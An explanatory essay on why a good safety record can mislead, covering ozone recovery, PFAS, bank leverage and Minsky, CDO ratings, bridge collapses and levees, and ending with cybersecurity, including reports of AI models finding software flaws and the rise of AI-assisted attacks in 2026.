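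Forecasts of ozone recovery have been too optimistic. In 2006, scientists expected ozone-depleting gases to fall back to their 1980 level in 2049, but by 2022 the forecast had slipped to 2066. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* attributes part of the delay to better estimates of how long the gases last and part to unexpected emissions. Some of those emissions came from unreported production. Old refrigerators and foam also turned out to hold large amounts of CFCs, which are still leaking out.

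The treaty also has a gap. It exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because its negotiators expected only 0.5 percent to leak and production to decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that this use instead grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 percent leaks. Together, these changes make the leakage roughly nineteen times what someone would have predicted in 2000 from steady use and the expected leak rate. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, calculate that, if nothing changes, the leaks could delay recovery by about seven years, with a range of six to eleven. Recovery would then come in about 2073, so it may be 47 years away in 2026, compared with the 43 years it seemed to be in 2006.

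Scientists found these problems because they kept measuring the air after the treaty had apparently succeeded. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed new monitoring stations for poorly covered regions, mostly in the global South, but could not agree on how to run them.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow", because factories, jobs and other products have grown up around the technology. Latency worsens both problems by delaying the evidence and giving the technology more time to become entrenched.

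CFCs fit the first half of the dilemma well, since nobody in 1930 knew enough atmospheric chemistry to foresee the damage. But CFCs were fairly easy to replace once manufacturers had found substitutes. Asbestos was much more entrenched, and millions of buildings still contain it long after many countries stopped installing it. Leaded petrol hardly fits the first half. Experts warned of the danger before the first sale, when the industry had few plants to abandon and officials could have waited for a longer study. The dilemma explains why some mistakes are hard to avoid, but people can also use it to excuse mistakes they had enough information to prevent.

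Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers often cite the dilemma but ignore Collingridge's recommendations for handling it. He did not think better prediction would be enough. He advised keeping several technical options open, so that no one depends on a single technology, and choosing designs whose mistakes are easy to discover and reverse. Many small units are better in this respect than a few huge ones. But keeping alternatives available costs money, and most will turn out to have been unnecessary.

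### Which warning signs came early

In 2001 the European Environment Agency, the European Union's environmental information body, published fourteen histories of hazards and asked whether people could have acted early enough to prevent harm. The cases include asbestos, CFCs and the oily industrial chemicals called PCBs, which build up in animal fat. According to the agency's second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the first drew twelve lessons from these cases, including to take account of ignorance as well as measured risk, and to monitor health and the environment for long enough to catch early warnings. The second volume added leaded petrol.

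Two of the most useful signs were persistence, or slow breakdown, and accumulation in the body. Chemists can measure both without waiting for anyone to fall ill. Caffeine's half-life in the body is about five hours, so someone who drinks the same amount of coffee every day never carries much more than a day's intake. If a substance had a half-life of three years, the same daily intake would build up to about 1,600 days' worth. A study lasting a few months would capture only the beginning of that rise.

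Persistence and accumulation don't prove that a substance is dangerous. Glass lasts for thousands of years and isn't toxic. Persistence is better evidence of how long any harm would last than of whether a substance is harmful. Lovelock's measurements showed that CFCs were accumulating, but not why that mattered, which Molina and Rowland later showed through their work on the chemistry.

The agency's histories focus on hazards that people recognised too late, so their selection problem is the reverse of the Pessimists Archive's. Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances with the EU, and its list of substances of very high concern has about 250 entries. Most of the rest have never caused a known disaster, which is fair evidence that a typical chemical is tolerable. It is weaker evidence about any particular chemical, because regulators have studied only a small minority in depth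 and some harms may not have appeared yet.

Testing has improved. Since 2007, EU law has required companies to supply safety data before they sell more than a tonne of a substance a year. Regulators can restrict a substance that is very persistent and accumulates strongly in living things even if nobody has shown that it is toxic. They would also check whether a new CFC damages the ozone layer, which nobody could have known to do in 1930. But people add each test only after learning about the harm it is meant to detect.

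### PFAS in 2025 and 2026

PFAS are thousands of synthetic chemicals that manufacturers have used since the 1940s in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. Their carbon-fluorine bonds are among the strongest in chemistry, which makes them useful and extremely persistent. In 1976 two American scientists reported compounds that looked like PFAS in blood from ordinary donors in five cities. The manufacturer 3M did not announce until 2000 that it would phase out PFOS, one of the most common PFAS.

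PFOA got past a standard test for accumulation, which measures how much of a substance builds up in fish. The test works well for chemicals that dissolve in fat, but PFOA binds to proteins in the blood, and fish get rid of it quickly through their gills. People take several years to get rid of half of it. By 2012, a panel studying residents near a DuPont plant in West Virginia had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2023, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed PFOA as a cause of cancer in humans.

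Nobody has a reliable total for the harm, and governments disagree about how much evidence they need before acting. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency limited six PFAS in drinking water and estimated that the rule would eventually prevent thousands of deaths. In May 2025 the agency said it would keep the limits for two of them, PFOA and PFOS, but give water suppliers two more years to comply, and would withdraw the limits for the other four. Europe has been adding restrictions. EU limits on PFAS in drinking water took effect in January 2026, and France banned PFAS in cosmetics and most clothing the same month. Another European proposal would restrict more than 10,000 PFAS as a group. Its supporters argue that these chemicals are so persistent that waiting for proof about each one would allow decades of build-up. Manufacturers reply that the group includes solid plastics such as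 Teflon, which the body hardly absorbs, and that some medical devices and computer chips depend on PFAS.

The phase-outs have worked where companies carried them out. The average level of PFOS in Americans' blood fell by more than 85 percent between 1999–2000 and 2017–2018, because people's bodies slowly cleared it once they took in less. Groundwater and soil have no comparable way to clear it, so water suppliers will be filtering out PFOS long after the last factory stops making it.

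## How calm markets and sound bridges lead people to take more risk

In finance, a good record changes people's behaviour until the record no longer applies. After years of low losses, bankers lend and borrow more, so the old loss rates reflect a more cautious business than the one they now run. Asbestos is different, because its fibres do the same damage whether or not anyone believes they are safe.

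### How a calm market shrinks a bank's margin

Many banks limit their borrowing according to how much the prices of their assets have moved recently. Suppose a bank uses this rule:

assets ÷ equity = 0.2 ÷ volatility

Equity is the owners' money, which absorbs losses first, and volatility is the typical size of a year's price swings. When markets calm down and volatility halves, the rule lets the bank double its assets with borrowed money:

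| | Before | After volatility halves |
|---|---|---|
| Measured volatility | 2% | 1% |
| Assets, as a multiple of equity | 10 | 20 |
| Fall in asset prices that wipes out the equity | 10% | 5% |
| That fall, as a multiple of measured volatility | 5 | 5 |
| Share of assets the bank must sell after a 2.5% fall to get back within its limit | 23% | 49% |

The bank's risk managers would report that nothing had changed, since it still takes a fall of five times volatility to ruin the bank. If price changes follow a bell curve, a fall that large should happen about once in 3.5 million years. But they measured volatility during a quiet spell. If the true figure is still 2 percent, a ruinous 5 percent fall is only two and a half times volatility and should happen about once in 160 years.

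The extra borrowing pays well in the meantime. If each dollar of assets earns a cent more than it costs to fund, a bank that goes from holding assets worth 10 times its equity to 20 times raises its yearly return on equity from 10 to 20 percent. A manager who stays at 10 times equity earns half the return competitors do, and may wait many years for a crash that justifies the decision.

Borrowed money also pushes up asset prices, which keeps losses low and makes the record look even better. When prices fall, this reverses. If a bank's assets are 20 times its equity, a 2.5 percent drop in their value wipes out half the equity, and the bank must sell almost half its assets to get back to the same ratio. Other banks with similar rules are selling the same assets, so prices fall further. Measured volatility then rises, the limit on borrowing tightens, and the banks have to sell still more.

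### Minsky's two theorems

The American economist Hyman Minsky argued that prosperity makes economies fragile. In *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992), he sorted borrowers by how their income compares with their debt payments. For example, three businesses might each owe $1 million at 5 percent interest, so that this year each must pay $50,000 in interest and repay $50,000 of the loan. The first has $120,000 to spend on its debts, which covers both payments. Minsky called this hedge finance. The second has $70,000, enough for the interest but not the repayment, so it has to replace old loans with new ones. He called this speculative finance. The third has $30,000 and can't even pay the interest without borrowing more or selling assets, which he called Ponzi finance.

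His first theorem is that an economy is stable under some mixes of these borrowers and unstable under others. If hedge finance dominates, the economy may well settle down after a disturbance, but the more speculative and Ponzi finance there is, the more likely the economy is to amplify the disturbance. His second theorem is that long periods of prosperity move an economy from a stable mix to an unstable one.

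The end can come when a central bank raises interest rates to fight inflation. At 8 percent, the business with $70,000 owes $80,000 in interest, so it becomes a Ponzi borrower without doing anything new. Businesses that can't pay their debts try to sell their assets at the same time, and prices collapse. In Minsky's account, this can start without a war or failed harvest.

Minsky didn't specify how long prosperity has to last, which makes his theory hard to refute. If a boom continues for another ten years, a believer can always say it hasn't gone on long enough.

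### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas, who had little else in common with Minsky, identified a similar problem in economic forecasting. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), he attacked the use of the Phillips curve, a pattern in past data in which unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. Some economists had concluded from it that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting permanently higher inflation.

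In Lucas's model, a producer who sees the price of her goods rise can't tell whether demand for them has grown or all prices are going up. She produces a little more in case it is the former. Across the whole economy, this gives

output above trend = θ × β × (actual prices − expected prices)

where β is how strongly producers respond to a real change in their own price, and θ is the share of unpredictable price movements that comes from differences between goods. In a period of steady policy, a statistician would find a reliable link between inflation and output. But if the government raises inflation for good, producers come to expect it, the difference in brackets returns to zero, and the extra output disappears. Erratic inflation also weakens the link by lowering θ. If general price swings go from contributing half of the variance to nine-tenths, θ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the same surprise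 has a fifth of the effect.

According to the Lucas critique, a relation estimated under one policy can change when people adapt to another. Lucas accepted that the forecasting models of his day predicted the next few quarters well, but he denied that this success was evidence about what would happen under a different policy. Similarly, a lender's record of defaults may predict next quarter's defaults well but be a poor guide to what happens if the lender uses it to justify lending to millions more people.

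The critique doesn't show how large the change will be. Keynesian economists tested for such changes in the 1970s data and mostly concluded that inflation and unemployment had risen together for other reasons.

### The years before 2008

From the mid-1980s, output and inflation became much steadier in the United States and other rich countries, and economists called this period the Great Moderation. American house prices had not had a large nationwide fall since the Depression. In July 2005 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of President Bush's Council of Economic Advisers, said in a television interview that they had never fallen nationwide. Between 2006 and 2012, they fell by more than a quarter.

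Rising house prices had kept mortgage defaults low. A homeowner who couldn't keep up the payments could sell at a profit or take out a new loan against the higher value. Lenders saw few defaults and relaxed their standards, which brought in more buyers and pushed prices up again. Many riskier "subprime" loans had a low interest rate for the first two years, and borrowers often counted on refinancing before it rose. In Minsky's terms, these borrowers were speculative at best, and they needed prices to keep rising.

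Banks bundled these mortgages into securities and divided each bundle into slices. Suppose the lowest slice takes the first 5 percent of losses, a slice rated BBB, a middling rating, takes the next 3 percent, and the slice rated AAA, the top rating, loses nothing until losses reach 20 percent. If a bundle loses 10 percent, its BBB slice is worthless and its AAA slice is untouched. Banks then bought BBB slices from many bundles, pooled them and sliced the pool again to make a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. Rating agencies rated much of the CDO AAA because they assumed that only a few of the BBB slices would fail together. That was plausible as long as house prices fell in one region at a time. But if every bundle in the country loses 10 percent, every BBB slice is worthless, and the CDO's AAA slice is worthless too.

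*The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018) quotes a finding by Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig that AAA securities backed directly by subprime mortgages had lost only 0.42 percent by the end of 2013. That is a lot for a AAA security, but less than the 2.2 percent lost on AAA securities backed by prime mortgages. AAA-rated collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) did much worse. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reports that Standard & Poor's had put the chance of a AAA-rated CDO defaulting within five years at 0.12 percent, and that about 28 percent defaulted. The consultancy Fideres says defaults among the agency's AAA-rated CDOs of asset-backed securities from 2006 were 5,000 times higher than predicted. The multiple depends heavily on which CDOs and forecasts an analyst compares.

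The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2011) interviewed people in these markets to find out how the ratings went so wrong. In *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, he found that the three main agencies rated these CDOs in two stages. One group rated the mortgage securities, and a separate group then took those ratings as given when analysing the CDO built on them. The specialists in mortgage securities had long worried mainly that borrowers would repay too early, a concern dating from American mortgage policy of the 1930s. Subprime mortgages looked better than prime ones by that standard.

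CDOs also removed a check on bad lending. Investors who bought the lower slices of mortgage securities had a strong reason to examine the loans, because they would be among the first to lose money if borrowers defaulted. In MacKenzie's account, CDOs displaced these investors by buying up the lower slices on a huge scale, which made it easier for lenders to relax their standards further. Mortgage securities had built their record while these investors were examining the loans, and ratings based on that record helped to end this scrutiny. In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund estimated losses on these CDOs at $290 billion, the largest category in its $1.4 trillion estimate for the crisis.

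Trust in a good record was only one cause. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that the AAA slices were on average 12.1 percent larger than a rating agency's own model implied. Before April 2007, 91.2 percent of the AAA notes met only the agency's standard for AA, the next grade down. The companies selling the CDOs paid for the ratings, so the agencies had a reason to be generous. But Luo, Tang and Wang (2009), in *CDO (Mis)Pricing*, attribute part of the error to a flaw in the record itself, the short histories of the underlying assets.

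Some of Minsky's own followers also rejected the popular description of 2008 as a "Minsky moment". Ertürk and Özgür (2009) name Paul Davidson and Jan Kregel among them in *What is Minsky all about, anyway?*. Kregel argued that under the new system of selling loans on, lenders' margins of safety had been too thin from the start, rather than gradually wearing away. That is a fair point about subprime lending, but it doesn't explain why so many investors accepted such thin margins after two calm decades.

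### Two centuries of calm markets and banking crises

One crisis can't show whether calm generally comes before trouble. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested the idea on data from 60 countries, covering 259 banking crises and up to 211 years of stock prices, ending in 2010. For each country and year, they measured how far stock market volatility was above or below its trend. They calculated the trend only from earlier years, so that they compared volatility with what investors at the time were used to.

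In one study, long spells of unusually low volatility predicted banking crises, but the level of volatility did not once factors such as inflation and government debt were taken into account. For each percentage point that volatility averaged below trend over five years, the chance of a crisis starting the next year rose by about one percentage point. That is a large increase, since a typical rich country has a banking crisis once every 37 years, or about a 2.7 percent chance each year. The increase was smaller after one calm year (0.64 points) or ten (0.84 points). The study's suggested explanation is that it takes a few years of calm to change people's expectations, and that after a decade the calm no longer seems unusual.

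They also looked for the steps in between. In 37 countries with data from the 1960s onwards, long calm spells came before lending booms. In 31 countries with data from the 1980s, they came before financial firms increased their assets relative to their equity. Both results fit the bank example.

Low volatility was a useful but far from precise warning sign. Given one year in which a crisis began and one in which none did, someone using only low volatility would pick the crisis year about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. Low volatility had no significant effect before 1914, when stock markets mattered much less to the economy and most banks were partnerships. The effect also disappeared in a sample of 24 rich countries between 1967 and 2006, with either of two lists of crises, which the researchers attribute to the small number of crises in that sample. Because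 nobody can assign calm markets to countries at random, a third factor, such as general optimism, could be causing both the calm and the lending.

Even so, someone who had used calm markets as evidence of safety would have had the sign wrong.

### Bridges stretched too far

After a run of successes, engineers have also built beyond what they understood. In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study of the collapses of large metal bridges: the Dee (1847), the Tay (1879), the Quebec (1907) and the Tacoma Narrows (1940). The engineer Henry Petroski, in American Scientist (2004), quotes their conclusion that designers had provided the strength that accepted methods required, but had unwittingly introduced "a new type of behaviour". Over time, engineers forgot the methods' assumptions and limits, until someone "simply extended the design method once too often".

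The Dee Bridge in north-west England collapsed the year after the government's inspector approved it. It used cast-iron beams with wrought-iron bracing, and its spans, at almost 100 feet, were the longest of their type. The inspector disliked this kind of bridge but, according to a historian whom Petroski quotes, he virtually admitted that he had approved the Dee Bridge because so many apparently successful ones already existed.

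In the nineteenth century, John Roebling studied how wind destroyed suspension bridges and steadied his own with diagonal cables. Later designers thought the cables unnecessary and left them out. During the 1930s they made suspension bridges narrower and more slender, and several began to move in unexpected ways. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, broke apart in a wind of 42 miles an hour. This kind of motion had been too small to matter in heavy, stiff bridges, so engineers could learn nothing about it from earlier successes. NASA's engineers made a similar mistake when they treated each safe return with damaged O-rings as a reason to accept the damage.

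The Tay Bridge fits this pattern less well. None of its spans was longer than engineers of the time were used to, and the official inquiry blamed poor design, construction and maintenance. Sibly and Walker also chose their cases from bridges that collapsed, so their study can't show how often engineers extended a design without it failing.

They noticed that the collapses came about thirty years apart, and suggested that each generation of engineers might fail to pass on its caution to the next. Two more bridges fell during construction in 1970, which led Petroski to predict another major failure around 2000. None came, but he decided that the prediction had been fulfilled by two new footbridges in Paris and London, which had closed because they swayed under people's feet. After a road bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover that 2007 "might still be in the range". If a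 swaying footbridge or a collapse in 2007 can fulfill the prediction, it isn't very exact. The explanation of how designs outgrow their methods is much more convincing than the thirty-year pattern.

### Building behind levees

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off the land beside it. It stops the small floods that would have reminded people they live on a floodplain, so they build more houses there. *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared decades of American land-use maps with the dates when levees were built. After construction, urban growth sped up by 62 percent on the protected land and by 29 percent in the surrounding counties. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) found that new levees raised the rate of house-building by more than 50 percent compared with unprotected areas.

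A levee can reduce total harm even if it leads people to build more. If it cuts the expected damage to each house by 90 percent and the number of houses behind it grows by half, total expected damage still falls by 85 percent. But the remaining damage comes in rare disasters, when water overtops or breaks the levee and sits deep behind it, and some houses can be worse off on average. If a house would have flooded once in 10 years with $10,000 of damage, but with the levee floods once in 100 years with $150,000 of damage, its average loss rises from $1,000 a year to $1,500. *Flood risk can be higher with levees than without them* (2016) reports that the Sny levee system on the Mississippi prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year, mostly to farming, yet up to a third of the homes behind it face a higher risk of damage than they would without it.

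Residents who move into a floodplain may also be reasoning well. *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025) quotes a 1977 argument by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott that although it might be best if nobody built on a floodplain, people build there because they know the government will protect them once there are enough houses. In the paper's simulations, three to four times as many people move into the floodplain when the government can't commit to a long-term plan as when it can. Banks that expect a rescue have a similar reason to take risks, and a good record achieved through rescues is weak evidence of how they would do without them.

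### Have people learned to resist the loop?

After 2008, regulators rewrote the international standards for banks. The new standards, known as Basel III, include a leverage limit that doesn't depend on measured volatility, so a calm market can't loosen it. But banks need capital worth only 3 percent of their total exposures, which would still let the bank in the example hold 20 times its equity. Basel III also lets regulators require extra capital during lending booms and release it in bad times. Britain released it in March 2020, but American regulators never imposed the extra requirement in the decade after they adopted the rule allowing it. In November 2025 they also relaxed the fixed leverage limit for the largest banks, partly because it discouraged those banks from trading government bonds. That may have been sensible, but Minsky would have expected the rules to loosen after a long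 calm.

Banks came through the pandemic well. US output fell by about 9 percent in the first half of 2020, but only four US banks failed that year, all of them small. Higher capital probably helped. But governments also sent enormous sums to households and businesses, and central banks bought bonds and lent freely, so we can't tell from 2020 how well banks would have done without that support.

In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed with about $209 billion in assets. It had invested heavily in long-term government-backed bonds, which carried almost no risk of default but lost value when interest rates rose sharply after years near zero. Depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Signature Bank and First Republic also failed that spring, and the Swiss government arranged the sale of Credit Suisse to its rival UBS. The largest American banks stayed sound, which counts in favour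 of the new rules. The American government guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, including those above the insurance limit, so large depositors may expect the same next time.

Outside finance, people often don't take enough extra risk to cancel out a gain in safety. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving so much more dangerously that it saved no lives overall. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested this in 2003 with data on state seat-belt laws. They found that belts reduced deaths, with no significant sign that drivers had become more reckless. Studies have also generally found that vaccinating girls against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer, does not encourage them to have sex earlier, as some parents had feared it would.

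The difference probably depends on how much people gain from taking more risk. A bank can measure a fall in volatility within weeks and borrow more in response to raise its profits. A driver who puts on a seat belt gains little from driving faster and still wants to avoid a crash. So people are more likely to take risks that make a good record unreliable when they watch that record closely and can profit from relying on it.

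Rules can also stop people from offsetting a safety gain, even when they would benefit from doing so. In *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, Ding and colleagues found that the levee effect in the United States weakened and then reversed from the late 1970s, after the federal government had introduced national flood insurance and restrictions on floodplain building. They attribute the reversal to those rules, although the evidence is mainly the timing. They also measured the growth of towns, not the flood risk itself. Most houses built before the rules are still there, behind levees that are now several decades older.

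## When attacks become cheaper, as in cybersecurity

Unlike natural disasters, cyberattacks are aimed at chosen victims. A company that has never lost data may have excellent defences, or it may not have been worth attacking. Its clean record fits both explanations. If the second is right, break-ins could begin once the company becomes worth attacking, even if it hasn't changed anything it does.

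### What makes an attack worthwhile

For someone who attacks for money, an attempt is worthwhile when

chance of success × value of the prize > cost of the attempt

Suppose a gang that attacks a company has a 1 in 20 chance of getting $1 million, an expected gain of $50,000. If an attempt takes $100,000 of skilled work, no sensible gang will try, and the company may go decades without a break-in. If the cost drops to $1,000, the company becomes an attractive target, even though its defences are no weaker. The decades without a break-in are no evidence that the defences work, because nobody was trying to break in.

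A fall in the cost of attacks can suddenly expose many targets that weren't worth attacking before. If the number of targets worth attacking is proportional to the cost of an attack raised to the power −0.7, a hundredfold fall in cost multiplies that number by 100^0.7, or about 25. The exponent is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. An exponent of −0.5 would multiply the number of targets by 10, and an exponent of −1 would multiply it by 100.

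The newly exposed targets offer attackers less, so the number of victims would grow faster than the attackers' income. Victims can also lose far more than attackers gain. In 2024, Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments in the United States, paid hackers a ransom of $22 million. Its owner put the cost of the attack that year at about $3.1 billion, roughly 140 times as much.

Some attackers have other aims. Spies usually don't want their victims to notice them. A government that could shut down a rival's power grid may hold back for fear of retaliation, so years of peace are weak evidence of what it would do in a war.

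### When one flaw reaches many victims

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance of a serious computer failure every year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies fail each year, rarely many more or fewer. If all the companies instead depend on one program that has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, the average is still ten, but all 1,000 fail together in about one year out of 100 and none fail in the other years. Most records of companies that share a program, even fairly long ones, would therefore show no failures.

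In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to organisations in at least 65 countries. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military and said Ukraine was the target. Maersk was a bystander, so calculating whether it was worth attacking would not have predicted its losses. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion, while researchers at RAND estimated between $3 billion and $57 billion.

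A shared component can fail without being attacked. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but airlines still cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The affected machines were less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but large organisations relied on many of them.

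Parametrix, an analytics firm, estimated that the outage cost $5.4 billion. Cyence, another analytics firm, estimated $1.7 billion, within a range of $1 billion to $3 billion. Tom Johansmeyer, who studies cyber insurance at the University of Kent, preferred the lower figure. In *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, he gave two reasons: the higher figure would make the outage costlier than WannaCry, a 2017 ransomware attack, and insurers had told him that total losses were not far above insured losses. The second reason is better, because the first rejects a large estimate partly for being larger than an earlier loss. The first reason also depends on how much WannaCry cost. Johansmeyer uses $4 billion, but Eling, in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, cites an estimate of about $8 billion.

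### How large data breaches get

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) studied 956 losses of personal data, mostly in the United States, between 2000 and November 2008. It measured each breach by the number of identities exposed. Above about 70,000 identities, breach sizes followed a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1, which implies an infinite average. The illustration about attack costs also uses 0.7, but we can't infer from breach sizes how many targets become worthwhile when costs fall.

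The rate of breaches rose faster than exponentially until July 2006 and then levelled off. Meanwhile, the mix of large and small breaches hardly changed, and it was about the same for businesses, schools, government agencies and medical institutions. Someone in 2003 could therefore have predicted the later mix of sizes well and still have badly underestimated the number of breaches.

More frequent breaches also make the largest one larger. With an exponent of 0.7, ten times as many breaches with the same mix of sizes would typically make the largest about 27 times as large, up to some limit such as the number of customers. The largest breach in the data probably exposed more than 90 million identities. In 2013, hackers stole data from all 3 billion Yahoo accounts.

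Maillart and Sornette also found that when one organisation had ten times as many employees as another, its worst breaches were about 20 times as large. They inferred that once attackers are inside an organisation, taking many identities is not much harder than taking a few.

Their figures are now dated, and later researchers have studied financial losses instead. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) started with 132,126 events from 2008 to 2020, but only 3,792 of them, fewer than 3 percent, had both a known loss and the company details needed for the analysis. The number of events rose until 2014 and then seemed to decline, while both the average and the median loss increased. Companies often don't disclose their losses, to protect their reputations, so the events with known losses may not be typical.

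*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) analysed more than 200,000 complaints to the French Gendarmerie, which polices the countryside and the outskirts of towns. It found that losses were heavy-tailed but had a finite average, which insurers need to set a price. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the victims were different and financial losses may grow more slowly than the number of identities. If a breach with 100 times as many identities costs only ten times as much, an exponent of 0.7 for identities becomes 1.4 for money, and the average is finite.

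### The case that economies can absorb the losses

People have been warning of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" since the early 1990s, and it hasn't happened. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London described a hypothetical attack on the financial system that would cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, complained that such debates took place without any figures for past losses, and compiled a list of 24 cyber catastrophes. Each had many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars:

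| Period | Events | Total loss (2025 dollars) | Costliest event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2004 | 14 | $293 billion | SoBig, $73 billion |
| 2005–2014 | 4 | $40 billion | Storm Worm, $17.5 billion |
| 2015–2024 | 6 | $23 billion | NotPetya, $13 billion |

The listed catastrophes cost about $356 billion in total over 27 years, not much more than the $320 billion that natural disasters cost in 2024 alone. The worst year was 2003, when losses were about $132 billion and about 800 million people used the Internet. By 2024, annual losses had fallen to $4.3 billion, even though exposure had grown about sevenfold, to 5.5 billion users. Johansmeyer concluded that economies can absorb such losses, and that governments should put more effort into recovering quickly.

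Johansmeyer also explains the limited losses by what he calls reversibility, which makes his case stronger than a track record alone. After Hurricane Ida, crews had to reach tens of thousands of damaged places, sometimes through debris, whereas engineers can often repair software by copying a fix or restoring a backup. After the CrowdStrike outage, staff had to restart many machines by hand, yet nearly all of them were working again within about ten days. But backups can fail. NotPetya wiped almost all of Maersk's copies of the data that controlled access to its network. The company recovered using one copy in Ghana, which survived because a power cut had disconnected it. Backups also can't restore privacy after medical records are stolen.

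Johansmeyer admits that the loss figures are poor. Many come from popular lists of the worst computer viruses, and several of the largest rely on one consultancy, mi2g, whose critics accused it of spreading fear. He argues that if the figures are exaggerated, the true losses were even more manageable. That is right about the total, but if mi2g overstated the losses of 2001–2004 and later analysts were more careful, part of the apparent decline did not happen. Some recent figures may also be too low, since the list puts losses from the Change Healthcare attack at $1.6 billion, about half of what the company's owner later reported.

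A bigger problem is that the list excludes small attacks, however numerous, and even very expensive attacks if they hit only one victim. In 2024 Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from Internet crime to the FBI, mostly from scams. That is nearly four times the list's total for that year. If attacks became much cheaper, most of the extra ones would probably hit smaller victims, and a list of catastrophes might not show the change for years.

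### Did attacks become cheaper in 2026?

AI has reduced the work of finding flaws. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its model Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in almost every piece of software the company pointed it at. The model then found a weakness in the mathematics of HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for checking that a message or website is authentic). Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK as an experimental system meant to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard, and nobody had put it into use.

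HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Working with one researcher, the model took about 60 hours and $100,000 to halve HAWK's effective key length. For a small version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but restoring their intended strength would require doubling the key size, which would remove much of HAWK's advantage over its rivals.

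Although $100,000 isn't a small sum, plenty of organisations could have spent it on human experts, and expertise was scarcer than money. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialise in this kind of cryptography. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, points out that the attack extended well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. HAWK's two years without a successful attack therefore partly reflected how few people had the skill and time to try those tools on it.

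The purpose of expert review is to find flaws before anyone depends on a system, so the result doesn't show that review has become worthless. Human researchers also break candidates late in the process. Anthropic mentions SIKE, which an attack broke in an hour on a laptop.

Criminals are using AI too, although it is hard to say how much difference it makes. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) collects published reports of attacks in which the attackers used AI or probably did:

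| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did part of the work on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The first column may exaggerate the growth because it counts reports, and journalists and security firms have become much more interested in AI. The rise in the second column, from 16 percent of reports in 2025 to 45 percent in 2026, is harder to explain by publicity alone, though reporters may favour the more autonomous cases. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes hackers becoming "AI agent babysitters". If one person can supervise several attacks at once, each attack needs less skilled labour, which was the main cost in the example of the gang.

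Security experts named the surge of attacks that autumn "Black October". The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that firms that help companies recover from break-ins had to refuse new clients, and that one, Sygnia, reached its limit on 29 October. How reversible an attack is depends on having enough people to repair the damage. A company that would have been running again in three days may wait weeks if the experts are busy elsewhere, so more frequent attacks can also make each attack more harmful. The article also reports that ransomware gangs were overloaded, which suggests that human labour still limits how many victims they can handle. The attacks continued in November, when hackers reportedly broke into the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform (Ma, 2026, *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of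 cyberattacks*).

### The dispute over Binance

The most expensive of these attacks is poor evidence that AI has made hacking cheaper. In late October, hackers stole $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, as saying that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now", but that explanation is convenient for the founder of a company that has just lost billions.

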